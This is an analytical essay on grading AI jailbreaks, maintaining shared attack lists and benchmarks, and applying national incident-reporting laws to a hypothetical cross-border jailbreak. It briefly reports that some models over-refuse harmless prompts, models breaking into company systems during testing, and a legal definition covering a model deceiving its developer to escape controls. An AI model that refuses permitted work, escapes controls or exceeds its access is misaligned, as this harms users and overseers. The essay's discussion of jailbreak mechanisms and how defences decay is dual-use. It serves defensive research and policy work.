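The CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover only hacking, although biological jailbreaks may be the most dangerous kind. Each developer grades biological jailbreaks in its own way. Anthropic judges at its sole discretion how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are, while OpenAI has used its own set of questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak that earned the top reward from one company would have earned any reward from the other.

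0DIN has the closest thing to a public severity scale. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes new scoring modules for subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and genetic manipulation. Each module scores an answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but a long, confident and wrong set of instructions might score higher than two correct sentences that solved a weapon maker's hardest problem.

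FAR.AI's cost measure covers chemical and biological attacks as well as hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also announced a minimum standard for safeguards that outsiders can apply to any leading model. These tools allow fair comparison between companies, but they measure a model's defences, not the harm a particular jailbreak could do.

Capability gain is harder to measure in biology than in hacking. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly make a pathogen to check a chatbot's instructions, so graders must rely on specialists' opinions or on experiments with harmless substitutes. They also need to know what a determined person could learn from textbooks and papers, and how much laboratory skill the person would still lack. Publishing a list of comparison tools would be risky because it would point readers to the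 best sources. A biological scale could still use the same four components if a small group of cleared specialists kept the baseline and published only the ratings.

### A blind trial with independent graders

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published evidence that different graders reach the same rating. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks, which would be a good opportunity to check whether graders agree. Even small differences in rating can matter on these scales. If each CJS level is four times as serious as the one below, graders who are two levels apart disagree about a jailbreak's seriousness by a factor of sixteen.

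A useful trial might use 40 jailbreaks that developers have already fixed, including some that work on several models. Graders from developers, government institutes and universities would receive the same evidence for each jailbreak, with the names of the company and the finder removed. They would work alone and score every component before seeing the total. In the first round they would choose their own comparison tools. Some weeks later they would rate a similar set of jailbreaks using a fixed list of tools.

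If ratings varied widely in the first round and much less in the second, graders would have disagreed mainly because they chose different baselines, and an agreed list would fix much of the problem. If graders using the same list still disagreed about capability gain, either the scale would be poorly worded or a typical report would contain too little evidence. If government graders rated the same evidence higher than everyone else did, they would probably be applying a different standard of acceptable risk, which better wording would not change.

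The trial could also test whether developers are biased when they grade jailbreaks of their own models. Some graders would see the developer's name with each finding and others would not. If a company's staff gave jailbreaks of its models lower severity ratings when they saw the name, and independent graders did not, that would be strong evidence of bias. Experienced testers may recognise a model from its style, so the organisers should ask those who were not shown the name to guess it, and should separately analyse the ratings from those who guess correctly.

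Graders could agree on a rating and still be wrong, because they could all share the same mistaken idea of what attackers can do. The organisers could check some of the cyber ratings by giving two similar groups of security professionals the same task on an isolated network. One group would use the jailbroken model and the other would use the best tools on the comparison list. If the group with the jailbroken model finished in a day and the other group needed a week, a rating of zero for capability gain would be too low.

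## Whether a shared list of attacks can be kept current and useful

A severity rating for a jailbreak can go out of date within months, and so can a list of jailbreaks. Developers block some of the listed attacks, people invent new ones, and new models respond differently to old attacks. A list that describes types of attack may stay accurate for years, but a list of exact test prompts starts to lose value once developers can train their models on it.

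### Catalogues, records and test sets

The best-known catalogue of types of attack on AI is MITRE ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on its catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and 84 techniques and 42 case studies in November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). A project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, some of which the November count may already include. MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting.

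OWASP publishes a much shorter catalogue, a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first. A hospital can use either catalogue to plan its defences, but neither shows whether the hospital's own chatbot is vulnerable.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database accept and publish reports of particular flaws and incidents in any AI system. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, neither had a process for passing reports to other organisations, so a developer has to watch both databases itself. According to MITRE, anyone may submit an incident to its incident-sharing scheme, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data.

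People run test sets of prompts against a model to see how often it gives a harmful answer. Two early test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are fully public. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built a less public one, the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its first full release, which combines 264 harmful requests with 12 known attacks. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,010 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime.

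| List | Size or contents | Who may contribute | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 84 techniques in November 2025, more since | Anyone | Anyone |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Anyone who gives a name | Anyone |
| AI Incident Database | Mainly incidents | Anyone, even anonymously | Anyone |
| MITRE incident sharing | Anonymised incidents | Anyone | Trusted contributors |
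| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Researchers who make their attacks public | Anyone |
| AILuminate Jailbreak 1.0 | 264 requests, 12 attacks | Anyone may propose an attack | Authorised reviewers; results are public |
| FORTRESS | 1,010 prompts | Scale AI's expert testers | Anyone for 500 prompts |

In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that collects results from 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that in its prompt injection tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It also develops benchmarks with NVIDIA, but still published a poor result for NVIDIA's model.

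### Maintaining a test set

MLCommons has documented the upkeep of its test set in unusual detail. Its team collects attacks from papers, practitioners and outside submissions rather than inventing its own. The team tries each attack in several configurations on about 15 practice requests and three models, then keeps the configurations that work best. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates. Some inventors of attacks had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, some had tested older and weaker models, and some had tuned the attack to one model. A list that copied published rates without checking them would therefore contain many that are not comparable.

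The harmful requests also need screening. MLCommons began with about 12,000 public requests and ran them on 12 models. It kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, and preferred those that most of the others handled safely. A jailbreak can add nothing to a request that every model already answers, and a request may not be a good test if no model ever answers it. Two reviewers then chose 24 requests in each of 11 categories, such as violent crime and privacy.

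A shared list also has to handle duplicates, because one popular jailbreak may arrive in dozens of slightly different wordings. A computer can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the text, but changing a single comma produces a different hash, so somebody has to compare how the attacks work. MLCommons (2026) sorts attacks into 17 mechanisms and assigns each attack to exactly one. This prevents the same attack from being counted under two labels, but two attacks with the same mechanism may still differ in important ways. Testing whether a classifier trained to block one also blocks the other would be a useful further check.

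Labelling the answers is harder than labelling the attacks. MLCommons gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores low on the first scale and high on the second. An AI judge does most of the scoring. MLCommons reported that the judge in the October 2025 draft version had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. The error rate in version 1.0 is still above target, and the team had to leave one of the 12 attacks out of its results because the judge could not assess it properly.

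Labels also need to cover refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Fortress*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 13 out of 100 for risk but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74 and refused almost none.

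When new models come out, the maintainers have to run the whole set of attacks again. MLCommons chose ten open-weight models by downloads, but could not finish testing two because the company hosting them changed its service. For the remaining eight, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have detected the attacks, failed to interpret the altered requests, or given answers that the judge misclassified.

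Version numbers keep people from mistaking changes in the test for changes in model safety. In *AILuminate Security*, which describes the draft version, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported that attacks lowered safety scores by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 models. The figure for version 1.0 is 7.57 points. MLCommons had changed the models, the attacks, the requests and the judge between versions, so the smaller figure does not show that models became much safer in a year. Measuring progress would require running the old version on the new models. To make this possible, Goel and colleagues recommend keeping a list of the exact components of each version, a log of every prompt and answer, and hashes that would reveal any later change.

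The last step is retiring old attacks, which has a large effect on scores. The draft benchmark weighted all attacks equally, although the least effective one had almost no effect on any model. Every obsolete attack left in that kind of average makes all models look safer. But deleting obsolete attacks would be a mistake. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness sometimes rose and sometimes fell between versions. *JailMeter* (2026) found that small models sometimes resist a complicated jailbreak only because they cannot follow its instructions, so an attack that fails today may succeed on a more capable model. The maintainers could move old attacks to an archive that they still run on every new model but no longer count in the score.

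### What another laboratory needs to know

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak of an invented model, Heron 4. An entry that another laboratory could reproduce might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | J-0417, version 2 |
| Attack | Mechanism 9; exact text in a restricted file, with its hash |
| Model | Heron 4, build of 3 September 2026 |
| Access route | Developer's programming interface, from Portugal |
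| Settings | Temperature 0.7; no added instructions or tools; new conversation each time |
| Trials | 24 harmful requests, 20 attempts at each |
| Successes | 168 of 480 attempts (35%), covering 19 of the 24 requests |
| Same requests without the attack | 5 of 480 attempts (1%) |
| Judge | Two trained people, both of whom must find the answer usable |
| Retest | Build of 5 October 2026: 6 of 480 attempts |
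| Other identifiers | None |

The access route matters because a company may use classifiers on its website but not on its programming interface. Temperature also matters because it controls how much a model's answers vary. If a second laboratory set it to zero, the model would give nearly the same answer every time, and the laboratory would learn little more from 20 attempts than from one.

The exact build of a model matters because names are unreliable. MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped generate its attacks, but it missed one because the model's hosting company offered it under a slightly different name. MLCommons noticed only after testing. If the developer has since replaced the build, a second laboratory can only check the saved answers.

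The two success figures for Heron 4 lead to different conclusions under FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, which is success on three quarters of the requests. The attack meets the threshold if one success in 20 attempts is enough, because it worked on 79% of the requests. With one attempt per request, it would succeed on only about a third of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this problem with real attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, and two of the attacks swapped ranks when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving every attack the same number of tries and reporting how failures accumulate.

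### How much a public list loses

The clearest measurement of decay comes from classifiers, not the models they protect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 new ones for the study. The best classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, though one of IBM's classifiers dropped by only 6.5 percentage points.

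Young suggests that the classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. That probably explains part of the difference, but the new prompts were also harder. Many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research, whereas many of the public ones were well-known jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain a gap of 57. But the study cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty, which would require public and unpublished prompts of the same kind.

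Scale AI published 500 of the 1,010 prompts in FORTRESS and kept the rest private to prevent developers from training on them. If older models did equally well on both halves but a new model did much better on the public half, its developer probably trained on the public prompts, perhaps by accident. Scale AI's leaderboard scores combine both halves. Publishing separate scores would show outsiders how fast the public half was losing value.

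Keeping prompts private protects them only partly. To test a model that runs on a company's own servers, the tester has to send that company the prompts, which it may log. Scale AI has tested hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so those companies may have received all the private prompts. MLCommons avoided this problem in version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark by testing only open-weight models, under an arrangement that let it control who kept the data, so the benchmark does not yet cover the closed models that most people use. Its 264 harmful requests come from a public set, so only the attacks are secret. MLCommons has 12,000 private requests in each language for its ordinary safety tests, and plans to use these in later versions of the benchmark.

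Attacks can also become less effective without anyone training on a list. *JailMeter* reran 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that they generally worked less well on newer models. Developers may have learned from the published methods or simply improved their safety training. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model, but it matters to a list's maintainers. If general safety training caused the decline, new attacks would become less effective too. If developers blocked only the listed attacks, a good score on the list would be little evidence that a model could resist new ones.

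Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed test sets create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. In a Gray Swan competition, people broke all 50 AI agents and caused about 60,000 policy violations. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. Competitions like this can keep supplying a shared list with new attacks. However, one model may do worse than another because it attracted more skilled attackers, so maintainers still need a common set of attacks for comparing models.

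NIST found in competition data that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Maintainers with little money could therefore reduce the work of retesting by collecting new attacks on the most robust models first and trying those on the rest, although these attacks are also the most dangerous to publish.

### One flaw with several numbers, or none

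A list is more useful if people can tell when an entry describes the same flaw as an entry elsewhere. This takes some effort even for ordinary software. The US National Vulnerability Database builds on CVE entries, so a jailbreak that falls outside CVE will not normally appear there. The European database that ENISA opened in 2025 gives entries its own numbers and shows the matching CVE identifiers. The EU directive behind it defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak might fit that broad definition, but few are likely to be listed because the database relies heavily on CVE. China has two main national databases, CNNVD and CNVD, with separate numbering. Both list software bugs, but it is less clear whether either would accept a jailbreak.

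A software flaw such as the prompt injection bug in GitLab could therefore get four numbers. A bank that merged the databases without matching the entries would count it as four bugs and might assign four people to it. Worse, a Chinese supplier might warn the bank about the flaw by its CNNVD number while the bank's scanner searched only for CVE identifiers.

No outside body has given the jailbreak of Heron 4 a number. Its finder might describe it in a blog post, Mozilla's 0DIN might list it under a different title, and newspapers might each give it their own nickname. If the developer then announced that it had blocked "the recent jailbreak", customers would have to guess which one it meant. A single number can also cover more than one attack. A company that said it had dealt with the problem in CERT/CC's 2025 note might have stopped only Kuzsmar's jailbreak or only Liddle's.

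Countries could fix most of this without agreeing on a single numbering system. Each list could record the other lists' numbers and state whether a related entry describes the same attack, a variant of it, or the same attack on another model. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research centre, built its AI incident records on STIX, a format that security teams already use to exchange data about cyberattacks. STIX records can include references to outside databases. People would still have to decide which entries match, which is especially hard when two lists keep the attack text secret. The lists' staff could compare hashes of the text without revealing it, but they would find only exact copies.

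### Language and national law

Most test sets are strongest in English. MLCommons publishes results for ordinary safety tests in English and French and has been working on Chinese and Hindi with partners in Singapore and India, but its jailbreak tests are in English. Translating the prompts would not be enough, because an attack may depend on wording that is lost in translation, and the judge must also understand the new language. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks in languages for which models have little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when they used keywords to decide whether an attack had worked, but 2.7% when an AI judge was instructed to also consider how useful the answers were. A list that used the keyword method would have rated these attacks as highly successful, even though they mostly produced nothing useful.

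Countries also disagree about which answers are harmful. They agree most about weapons. FORTRESS bases its categories on US and international law, including the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined. Agreement is weaker on political violence, since one government may be allied with a group that another considers terrorist, and weaker still on speech. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but generally legal in the United States. China's rules for generative AI prohibit content that undermines national unity, so a model that wrote a persuasive essay for Taiwanese independence would fail a Chinese test. An American test might count the essay as correct and a refusal as an error.

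A shared list could accommodate different national rules by storing the facts about an answer separately from the verdict on it. MLCommons already keeps its scoring guide separate from the rules that turn scores into violations, so that it can revise one without the other. A German and an American institute could likewise use the same attack and saved answer but apply different rules. This would work best for the score for practical help, because people in both countries can judge whether instructions for a poison would work. The score for treating an act as acceptable would be harder to share, because scoring it depends on first agreeing that the act is wrong.

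Without a separate verdict for each jurisdiction, a developer that received a report from abroad might not know whether its safeguards had failed or worked as intended. A jailbreak that unlocks only political essays may be a serious flaw to a regulator in Beijing and of no interest to one in Washington. If both used the same list and recorded only "success", the success rate each saw would depend partly on the other's law.

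### How open a list should be

There is little reason to restrict catalogues of attack types. Attackers can learn them from published papers, and small companies need the descriptions to plan their defences. These companies could learn a good deal from a description of an attack class and its remedy without seeing a working prompt, since every weakness reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* has known defences.

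Working prompts are a harder case. When they are public, as with JailbreakBench, anyone can check a claim, find mistakes in the labels or train a classifier. But developers can also train on them to improve their scores, and attackers can copy them. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no lasting value.

MLCommons publishes its general method, its categories of attack and the overall grade of each model. It withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks, but keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in its working group on AI risk. Their involvement adds expertise but makes review by someone without a commercial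 interest more important. Under the draft version, MLCommons also described the attacks privately to the owners of the models it had tested, so the owners could still fix their models without the attacks being made public.

The right degree of openness may depend on the harm. For mass-casualty weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models, because results for each model would help an attacker choose one. Experts on child sexual exploitation, however, advised that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error.

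A randomised trial could show whether open lists do more good than harm. A team could write 600 attacks that unlock only mildly harmful answers, then divide them at random into three groups of 200. It would publish one group, share another privately with model developers and classifier makers, and keep the third secret. After six months and again after a year, it would test all 600 attacks, plus new variants of each, on the newest open-weight models and classifiers. Because the attacks would be assigned at random, a difference between the groups could not simply reflect the attacks' difficulty, as it might in Young's study.

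If the published attacks stopped working but their variants did not, developers would have blocked the wording without fixing the weakness. In that case, test prompts should stay secret and change often. If the variants failed too, publication would have improved the defences. If private sharing did just as well, there would be little reason to accept the risks of publishing. Developers of hosted models could also check whether publication led more people to try the attacks, by counting how often users tried attacks from each group. The trial could not settle whether to publish attacks related to biological weapons, because very few people might copy them but one success could kill thousands.

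## Whether reporting laws in different countries can work together

The people who run a shared list can decide which attacks to accept and how much to publish, but developers have less choice when a law requires them to report. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in it. Chinese rules have given companies two days since 2021.

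The event that triggers a reporting duty matters more than the time allowed to report. Most of these laws require a report only after an attacker has used a weakness or someone has been harmed, so they don't cover a newly found jailbreak. In China, the reporting period can start as soon as a company learns of a weakness, which makes it hard to keep an embargo that includes a Chinese developer.

### The EU's duties for software

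The European Union's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to a network, along with any remote computing they depend on. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

A manufacturer, which here includes a software company, must report a vulnerability once reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it "without permission of the system owner". It must also report severe incidents, such as those that could put malicious code on users' computers. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), each notice goes to the company's national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), to the CSIRTs of other EU countries where the product is available, and to ENISA.

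The reporting period starts when the company is reasonably certain, after a prompt first assessment, that someone has exploited the vulnerability. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a company does not have to report an unpatched vulnerability if there is no evidence of malicious use. Exploitation by ethical hackers or paid testers does not trigger the duty either, according to Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A company therefore does not have to report a jailbreak that only a researcher has used, though anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily.

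If criminals start using the jailbreak, whether the company must report it depends partly on how people reach the model. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a service used only through a web browser generally is not. A chatbot's phone app would fall under the Act, and the model behind it might too, because the app cannot work without that model. The same company might not have to report a jailbreak of the same model on its website.

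The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover open-weight models. It defines software as computer code, and the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) says this generally means source code or the machine code that a processor runs. A model's weights are neither, although the program that loads them is software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that free open-source software is usually not "placed on the market", but may be if it helps its maker earn money from other products. If a developer gives away a model and sells a hosted version, the free model might or might not count as placed on the market. The Commission has said that it may issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act.

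The phrase "without permission of the system owner" also fits some attacks better than others. A hospital has not given permission when an attacker uses prompt injection to take over its email assistant. A person who jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer owns the system, so the definition does not seem to cover them, whatever they do with the answers. A paying user who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot is somewhere in between, because the developer allowed the user to access the system but prohibited jailbreaking it.

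### The EU's duties for AI models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Standard Intelligence summarises a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that has caused none of these does not meet the definition.

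The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these developers, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does for companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Soares (2026) says in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the code still have to report without undue delay.

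The code also gives the AI Office a slower way to learn about a jailbreak that has caused no harm. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been seriously undermined. One of the code's examples of such grounds is a near miss, in which a serious incident involving the model "or a similar model" could have happened but did not. A universal jailbreak that allowed users to get help making biological weapons might qualify, whether it worked on the signatory's model or a competitor's.

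The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to send it. The AI Office might therefore learn of the jailbreak weeks later, from a revised risk assessment, when it could do little to help contain the attack.

Companies have sometimes told the Commission more than the law clearly required. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic informed it of security incidents in their own testing before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In Anthropic's case, its models had broken into three companies' systems. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine model developers on 2 August, which gives companies a reason to report when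 they are unsure whether they must.

Makers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, will have their own duty to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

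### China's duties

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own hardware or software must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The report must include the vulnerability's technical characteristics and the affected product and version. The rules encourage outside researchers to report to the ministry but do not require it. They also forbid giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

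It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules, because they do not define the term precisely enough to settle how it applies to a model's behaviour. A bug in the program that runs the model would certainly count.

Of the laws compared here, China's 2023 measures on generative AI are the most likely to cover a jailbreak that has harmed no one. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China and discovers illegal output must stop the output, correct the model (for example by retraining it), and report to the authorities. These duties apply even if no one has been harmed, and the measures set no deadline in hours or days. If a researcher showed the company that a jailbreak could produce bomb-making instructions or a banned political essay, the company might have to report it. But because the duty concerns the output, the company might be able to comply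 without explaining how the jailbreak works.

Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most must report within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. A jailbreak found in a test would not normally count as such an incident.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they must report within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

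The law's definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A jailbreak with no known harm fits none of these descriptions, and a jailbreak that helped a gang steal ten million dollars from a bank usually wouldn't either.

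Members of the public can also report incidents, but the law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires them to explain why the event qualifies. The state exempts the reports from public records requests but shares them with legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). The office will publish a summary each year from 2027. LawAI considers it unclear what consequences a report will have, so a finder who wants a model repaired has little reason to report to the state first.

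New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk explains that lawmakers amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so it probably won't cover a harmless jailbreak either. A new office in the state's financial regulator can let developers meet the incident-reporting requirement by complying with federal rules instead.

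The federal government may try to remove such state duties. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no deadline for reporting jailbreaks.

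### Britain, South Korea and India

Britain mainly requires the organisations that suffer an attack to report it. Under regulations from 2018, operators of essential services and some digital services have 72 hours to report a serious incident to their regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add an initial notice within 24 hours. If criminals used a jailbroken chatbot to attack a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but these rules would not require the chatbot's developer to do so. AISI learns about jailbreaks through its own testing and its agreements with companies.

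South Korea gives online service providers 24 hours to report a break-in. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to have a system for managing safety incidents, but that requirement does not set a deadline for reporting a particular jailbreak.

India's deadline is shorter and its wording broader. Since 2022, companies have had six hours to report a long list of cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national response team. The list includes "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting AI systems. A literal reading might cover a stranger's repeated attempts to jailbreak a hosted model, even if they all failed. CERT-In is very unlikely to want a report every time a user tries a known trick on a chatbot, but the text does not exclude such attempts.

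| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Is a harmless jailbreak covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after the 72-hour notice for incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, advanced models | Developers | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not as an incident, but perhaps in an updated Model Report |
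| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| China, vulnerabilities | Makers of network products | Industry ministry | 2 days | Unclear |
| China, generative AI | Providers of public services | Relevant authorities | No fixed period | Probably, if the output is illegal |
| China, incidents | Network operators | Mainly cyberspace authorities | 1 to 4 hours | No |
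| California | Advanced-model developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers | State office | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Britain | Essential and some digital services | Regulator | 72 hours | No |
| South Korea | Online service providers | Internet security agency or ministry | 24 hours | No |
| India | Companies and public bodies | CERT-In | 6 hours | Unclear |

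### One attack on three models

Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a jailbreak that gets three models to write working malware. One is a closed model from a US company with its main EU office in Dublin. Another is an open-weight model from a French company, and the third is a Chinese company's chatbot. All three models are offered in the EU and count as having systemic risk. On 7 December 2026 she reports the jailbreak to the companies, and they agree to keep it from the public for 60 days.

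The researcher herself has no duty to report to any government. She may voluntarily tell Germany's CSIRT, and the Cyber Resilience Act prevents this from creating new obligations for her. She would have to contact the team directly, because ENISA's reporting platform does not yet take voluntary reports, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

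At first, neither the American nor the French developer has to file an incident report, because nobody has misused the jailbreak. Each should consider whether the jailbreak undermines its Model Report. If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the Chinese developer may have to send the ministry a report with a technical description by 9 December. The ministry could then have the method while it still worked on the American model and on every downloaded copy of the French one. The other developers would have had two days to respond, and they might never learn who else had read the report.

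On 4 January the American company discovers that a gang has used the jailbreak in the company's phone app to write malware that shut down a Spanish water company's computers for a day.

| Date | Deadline or event |
|---|---|
| 7 December | Researcher tells all three developers; embargo begins |
| 9 December | Chinese developer reports to the ministry, if the rule covers jailbreaks |
| 4 January | American developer learns of the attack in Spain |
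| 5 January | Early warning to the Irish CSIRT, if the misuse counts as exploitation |
| 7 January | Fuller notice to the Irish CSIRT |
| 9 January | American developer reports to the AI Office under the code |
| 5 February | Agreed date of publication |

The five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach applies to the AI Office report because a one-day shutdown is probably not "irreversible". If the disruption were irreversible, the report would be due on 6 January. The incident would not count as a catastrophe in California or New York, so the company would not have to report it to either state, even if its headquarters were in California.

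The notice in Ireland could also break the embargo. The Irish team would normally pass it to every EU country where the app is available. The American company would also have to tell affected users, and perhaps all users, about the jailbreak and anything they could do to protect themselves. If it didn't do so in time, the authorities could tell them instead. The French company might then read about the jailbreak in the press a month before the agreed date.

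The Act allows a CSIRT to delay passing on a notice about a vulnerability under coordinated disclosure until the parties consent to its release. However, the Commission's regulation on such delays, in the copy by Springlex (2026), refers to a case in which the team that first receives the notice has itself learned of the vulnerability through coordinated disclosure. If the researcher had told only the German team, the Irish team might not meet that condition. She would do better to ask the developers at the start which national teams they would report to, and include those teams in the embargo.

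The French developer might never discover that someone had misused its model, because people run it on their own machines. The code requires signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the press and research papers, but this would help only if somebody publicly identified the model. News of the attack in Spain would still give the developer a reason to update its own Model Report, since the attack involved a similar model.

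The Chinese developer could face conflicting duties. If criminals used its chatbot for a similar attack in Europe, the AI Act would require it to give the AI Office relevant information about the incident, but Chinese rules might forbid it from sending details of an unpublished vulnerability abroad. It might be able to report the harm and leave out the method, but signatories to the code are expected to explain which safeguards failed and which inputs caused the failure.

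The researcher could avoid the December leak by telling the Chinese company only after the American one had blocked the attack. A short delay is easy to defend for a jailbreak that could help cause mass casualties. It is harder to defend for one that helps with ordinary malware, because the Chinese company's users would stay exposed for longer and Chinese researchers could reasonably treat American companies the same way.

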